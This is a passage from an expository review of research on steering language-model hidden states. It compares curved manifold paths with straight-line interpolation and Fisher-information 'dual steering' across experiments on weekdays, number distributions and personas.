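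| Task | Total output distance, straight path | Total output distance, curved path | Fit to state curve, straight line | Fit to state curve, path found from outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.24 | 0.47 |

Part of the gain in the forward test follows from how the curve is fitted. The curve passes exactly through the average states for Tuesday and Wednesday, and with only a few layers left, the model will tend to answer "Tuesday" at the first and "Wednesday" at the second. A chain of straight segments joining the daily averages would pass through the same points. Without a comparison to such a chain, the result shows that passing through the intermediate averages helps, but not that a smooth curve works better than straight segments.

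The two methods also changed different amounts of the state, which may explain some of the difference in outputs. On the curved path, the researchers altered only the 64 chosen directions and kept the rest of the prompt's own state. On the straight path, they replaced the whole state with a point between two averages.

The reverse test doesn't have these problems, but its score counts only the directions in which the state curve extends. The path found from the outputs could therefore leave the curve in other directions without lowering the score.

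In another experiment, the researchers assigned 25 unrelated words to the cells of a five-by-five grid and gave the model a random walk of 2,048 words, each a neighbour of the previous one on the grid. They then fitted a two-dimensional surface to the hidden states. Moving a state along one coordinate of the surface shifted the predicted position horizontally and left its vertical position almost unchanged, while moving it in a straight line again made the predicted position jump. The surface must come from the prompt, because nothing in ordinary text arranges these words in a grid.

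### A distribution inferred from the prompt

No weekday lies between Tuesday and Wednesday, so no prompt can show what a natural hidden state between them would look like. *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a quantity that can vary almost continuously. Its prompts are long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution, such as "533,460,689". The smallest Llama 3.2 model, with about a billion parameters, has a single token for every number from 0 to 999, so researchers can directly compare its next-token probabilities after a comma with the distribution that generated the list.

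After about 100 numbers, the two match closely. A hundred samples with a standard deviation of 100 are too few to trace a bell curve, so the model seems to start with a prior that favors normal distributions.

The researchers varied the mean from 300 to 700 with the standard deviation fixed at 100, then varied the standard deviation from 20 to 200 with the mean fixed at 500. The hidden states at the commas traced two smooth, strongly curved lines in roughly perpendicular directions. Other models from the Llama, LFM and OLMo families gave similar results.

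These two lines don't determine the rest of the surface. If the mean and the spread each contributed a separate vector to the hidden state, adding a displacement along each line would predict the state for any combination of the two. Sarfati and colleagues tried this, and the predictions didn't match the actual average states. Modeling a hidden state as a sum of points on separate curves is therefore too simple for this pair of quantities.

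In another experiment, the first 1,000 numbers had a mean of 300 and the rest had a mean of 700. The model's predicted mean moved to 700 quickly. The spread of its prediction first widened and took about 300 more numbers to return to 100. An ideal observer who assumed one fixed distribution for the whole list would adapt much more slowly. After 300 new numbers, its predicted mean would be only about 392, with a standard deviation of 196. The model evidently gives more weight to recent numbers. When the list switched back and forth several times, the model adjusted faster at later switches.

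In the steering test, the researchers moved last-layer states for lists with a mean of 300 towards the states for lists with a mean of 700. Moving them in a straight line made the predictions much too wide by the time their mean reached 500. When the states followed a curve through the average states for the intermediate means, the standard deviation of the predictions stayed close to 100.

The softmax alone would not cause this widening. Halfway between two final hidden states, each log-probability is the average of the two original ones, up to a constant. For two exact normal curves with means 300 and 700, averaging the squared terms gives

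½[(x − 300)² + (x − 700)²] = (x − 500)² + 40,000

This is again a normal curve, with mean 500 and the same standard deviation of 100. The final normalization lengthens the halfway state, which should narrow the curve, so the widening probably comes from the tails, where the model's outputs depart from the normal curve. At 300, four standard deviations below a mean of 700, an exact normal curve has fallen to 0.03% of its peak. If the model gives such numbers slightly more probability than a normal curve would, the halfway prediction becomes flatter.

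The model also temporarily produced wide predictions without intervention, after the numbers switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700. So the straight path leaves the curve of constant spread, but it may stay within the set of states that the model can produce.

Sarfati and colleagues also steered the model using classifiers trained to recognize each mean from the hidden state. Adding a fixed vector, the difference between the classifier directions for 700 and 300, widened the predictions too. Changing the direction gradually with the mean kept the spread close to 100, but only for means between about 300 and 500.

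### Choosing steps by their effect on the output

The curved paths so far come from natural states. A second approach is to choose each step by its effect on the output, regardless of where natural states lie.

Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, apply it to the final hidden state. They start with a probe, a direction β for which β · h predicts whether the next word has some property, such as being female rather than male. The aim is to bring β · h to a chosen value while changing the output as little as possible. Let h₀ be the original state and w̄₀ its average row of W, weighted by probability. The KL divergence from the original output has the gradient w̄ − w̄₀ with respect to h, where w̄ is the average row at h. Where the divergence is smallest for a fixed value of β · h, this gradient must be parallel to β, so

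w̄ = w̄₀ + tβ

for some number t. Ordinary steering adds the probe to h, whereas this method, called dual steering, adds it to the average row.

In a toy example, the unfinished sentence is "He is my" and the vocabulary has three tokens, with rows (−1, 1) for "father", (1, 1) for "mother" and (0, −1) for "friend". The probe is (1, 0), and the aim is to make "father" and "mother" equally likely.

| State | father | mother | friend |
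|---|---|---|---|
| Start, (−3, 0) | 95% | 0.2% | 5% |
| Ordinary steering, (0, 0) | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Dual steering, (0, 1.15) | 48% | 48% | 5% |

Ordinary steering lowers the logit of "father" before the logit of "mother" is high, and "friend" gains probability in between. Dual steering keeps "friend" at 5%. If dual steering continues until "mother" has 95%, the state ends at (3, 0), so the state's path rises and then falls. The path is curved even though nobody fitted a curve to natural states.

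In their main theorem, Park and colleagues assume that the words affected by the concept form pairs such as "father" and "mother", and that probability is split between the two words in the same proportion for every pair. Under these assumptions, dual steering also keeps the distribution over everything else as close as possible to the original.

In practice, they take many small steps Δh that solve GΔh = εβ, where G is the Fisher matrix and ε is small. This fails when only a few tokens have noticeable probability. If "father" and "uncle" are the only candidates, G contains no information about the direction towards "mother". So they add a small multiple of the identity matrix to G, which lets the first steps spread probability over more tokens.

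Tests on Gemma-3-4B compared dual steering with ordinary steering for concepts such as verb form and English versus French. In one test, the context ended in "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", and the aim was to change verbs to the third person. Ordinary steering moved much of the probability to "to" along the way, while dual steering moved it directly from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". Across the concepts, dual steering better preserved the total probability of the word pairs, the distribution over all other words and the ranking of unrelated words.

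The advantage depends on the steering vector. When the vector was the difference between average hidden states, as is common in practice, ordinary steering often kept the distribution over everything else about as close to the original as the other method did, although the ranking of unrelated words could still change.

### Minimum-disturbance steps at earlier layers

Picozzi uses the same principle at any layer, with G now the Fisher matrix for the state at that layer. Let q be the gradient of the quantity to be changed, such as the log-odds of a true answer over a false one, so that a small step δ changes it by q · δ. Among all steps with the same q · δ, the least disturbing one is proportional to

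(G + αI)⁻¹ q

where I is the identity matrix and a small α keeps the step from becoming too long. The comparison method simply follows q.

Suppose that a unit step has a squared Fisher length of 100 in one direction and 1 in a perpendicular direction, and that either step raises the log-odds by 1. A step along the gradient that raises the log-odds by 1 moves half a unit in each direction and has a squared length of 25.25. A step almost entirely in the second direction can raise the log-odds by the same amount with a squared length of 0.99, about 25 times smaller. The possible reduction grows as the Fisher lengths in the two directions become more unequal.

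Picozzi predicted this ratio for 11 models, three objectives and three depths, and then measured it. Over 3,515 measurements, the median ratio of measured to predicted saving was 0.967. The predictions were less accurate for larger interventions, with the average ratio falling from 0.92 for the smallest to 0.76 for the largest. The saving was greatest in early and middle layers and shrank towards the output.

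Over longer paths, with the direction recalculated after every step, the total KL divergence between successive outputs was about 11 to 127 times lower than with the gradient. These paths changed the log-odds by at most 0.4, which multiplies the odds by only about 1.5. In an experiment on 30 facts in GPT-2, the odds of the new answer rose by a factor of about 148, and the disturbance to other tokens was 10.6 times lower than with the gradient.

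Picozzi calculated a steering vector from four prompts and added it to the hidden states of eight unseen prompts. The calculation used a Fisher matrix averaged over four reference prompts, whose predictions should stay the same. On average, the target quantity moved in the intended direction in all 24 combinations of model, objective and step size. The vector disturbed the reference texts 3 to 6 times less than steering with the gradient did. But these texts were continuations of the four reference prompts used to compute the matrix, so the experiment doesn't show how well the vector preserves behaviour on unrelated text.

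### Natural states or distinguishable outputs

Each approach does well on the measure it was designed for. Manifold steering keeps outputs close to a curve of natural outputs, and the Fisher step keeps KL divergence low. For small steps, the mathematics nearly guarantees some reduction in KL divergence, so the informative results are how large the reduction is and how long it lasts.

Wurgaft and colleagues describe both kinds of path as shortest paths under different measures of distance. In manifold steering, a step counts as longer where natural states are rare, while in the output-based version it counts as longer where the prediction changes quickly. They argue that the two measures lead to approximately the same paths, and their reverse test partly supports this.

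However, that agreement depends on the reverse test's requirement that outputs follow the curve of natural outputs, so a path from Monday to Thursday had to pass through predictions of Tuesday and Wednesday. Dual steering and the Fisher step have no such requirement. Park and colleagues show that a straight line between two values of w̄ gives outputs close to a weighted average of the two original distributions. Halfway from Monday to Thursday, those two days would each get about half the probability, and Tuesday and Wednesday would get little.

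Wurgaft and colleagues showed the effect of this restriction in a small video model that predicts the position of a car in a valley. The path of hidden states found from the outputs stayed close to the curve of natural states when the target outputs followed the natural outputs, but left that curve when the targets followed the shortest route through all possible distributions.

Whether a curve or a straight line is better depends on the purpose. There are no intermediate values between "father" and "mother", so a user would want probability to shift gradually from one to the other. Ages 36 and 91 have many values between them, and a prediction split between those two ages would be a poor result for a user who wanted 60.

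The choice between a curved and a straight path matters less where the data are nearly flat. *PersonaManifold* (2026) applies curved steering to the personas a model can adopt, and finds that the two paths almost coincide for some pairs of personas. For other pairs, the straight path crosses regions with no observed personas, and the model's text becomes incoherent. The ratio of the distance along the data to the straight-line distance predicts which case applies.

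Moving along a curve through average states may also change whatever usually accompanies the quantity, such as musical style in the case of song dates. The Fisher step is designed to avoid such side effects, but it can move the state a long way in directions that barely affect the measured output. The resulting state may be one that no prompt produces, and a Fisher matrix based only on the next token doesn't measure effects on later tokens.

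Neither method needs a manifold that contains all hidden states. Manifold steering needs a set of averages for one quantity, at one layer, with one kind of prompt. The Fisher step needs only derivatives at the current state, so it would work just as well if the states formed crossing planes or a shapeless cloud. The success of either method is therefore not evidence that all hidden states lie on one manifold.

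Fitting a curve usually also requires labels and a known order. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) replaced the labelled averages with a learned measure of distance. Their method reliably reached the intended answer on four arithmetic tasks, but its paths were more natural than those of other methods only when there were few possible answers.

The tasks limit what we can conclude from these results. In the experiments on weekdays and number lists, the steered quantity is also what the model is about to output, so the outputs have an obvious order. Wurgaft and colleagues say this may not be true for refusal and sycophancy. They also measured only next-token predictions. Most of the language models in these studies have 8 billion parameters or fewer.

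Even the curved paths consist mostly of states that no prompt has produced. The point for Tuesday is an average over many prompts, and the points between Tuesday and Wednesday come from the fitting method. The later layers produce orderly outputs from these states, but that doesn't show that prompts would produce states there. One could test this directly with the number lists by fitting the curve without any lists whose mean is near 525, then recording the states for such lists and measuring how far they are from the curve.
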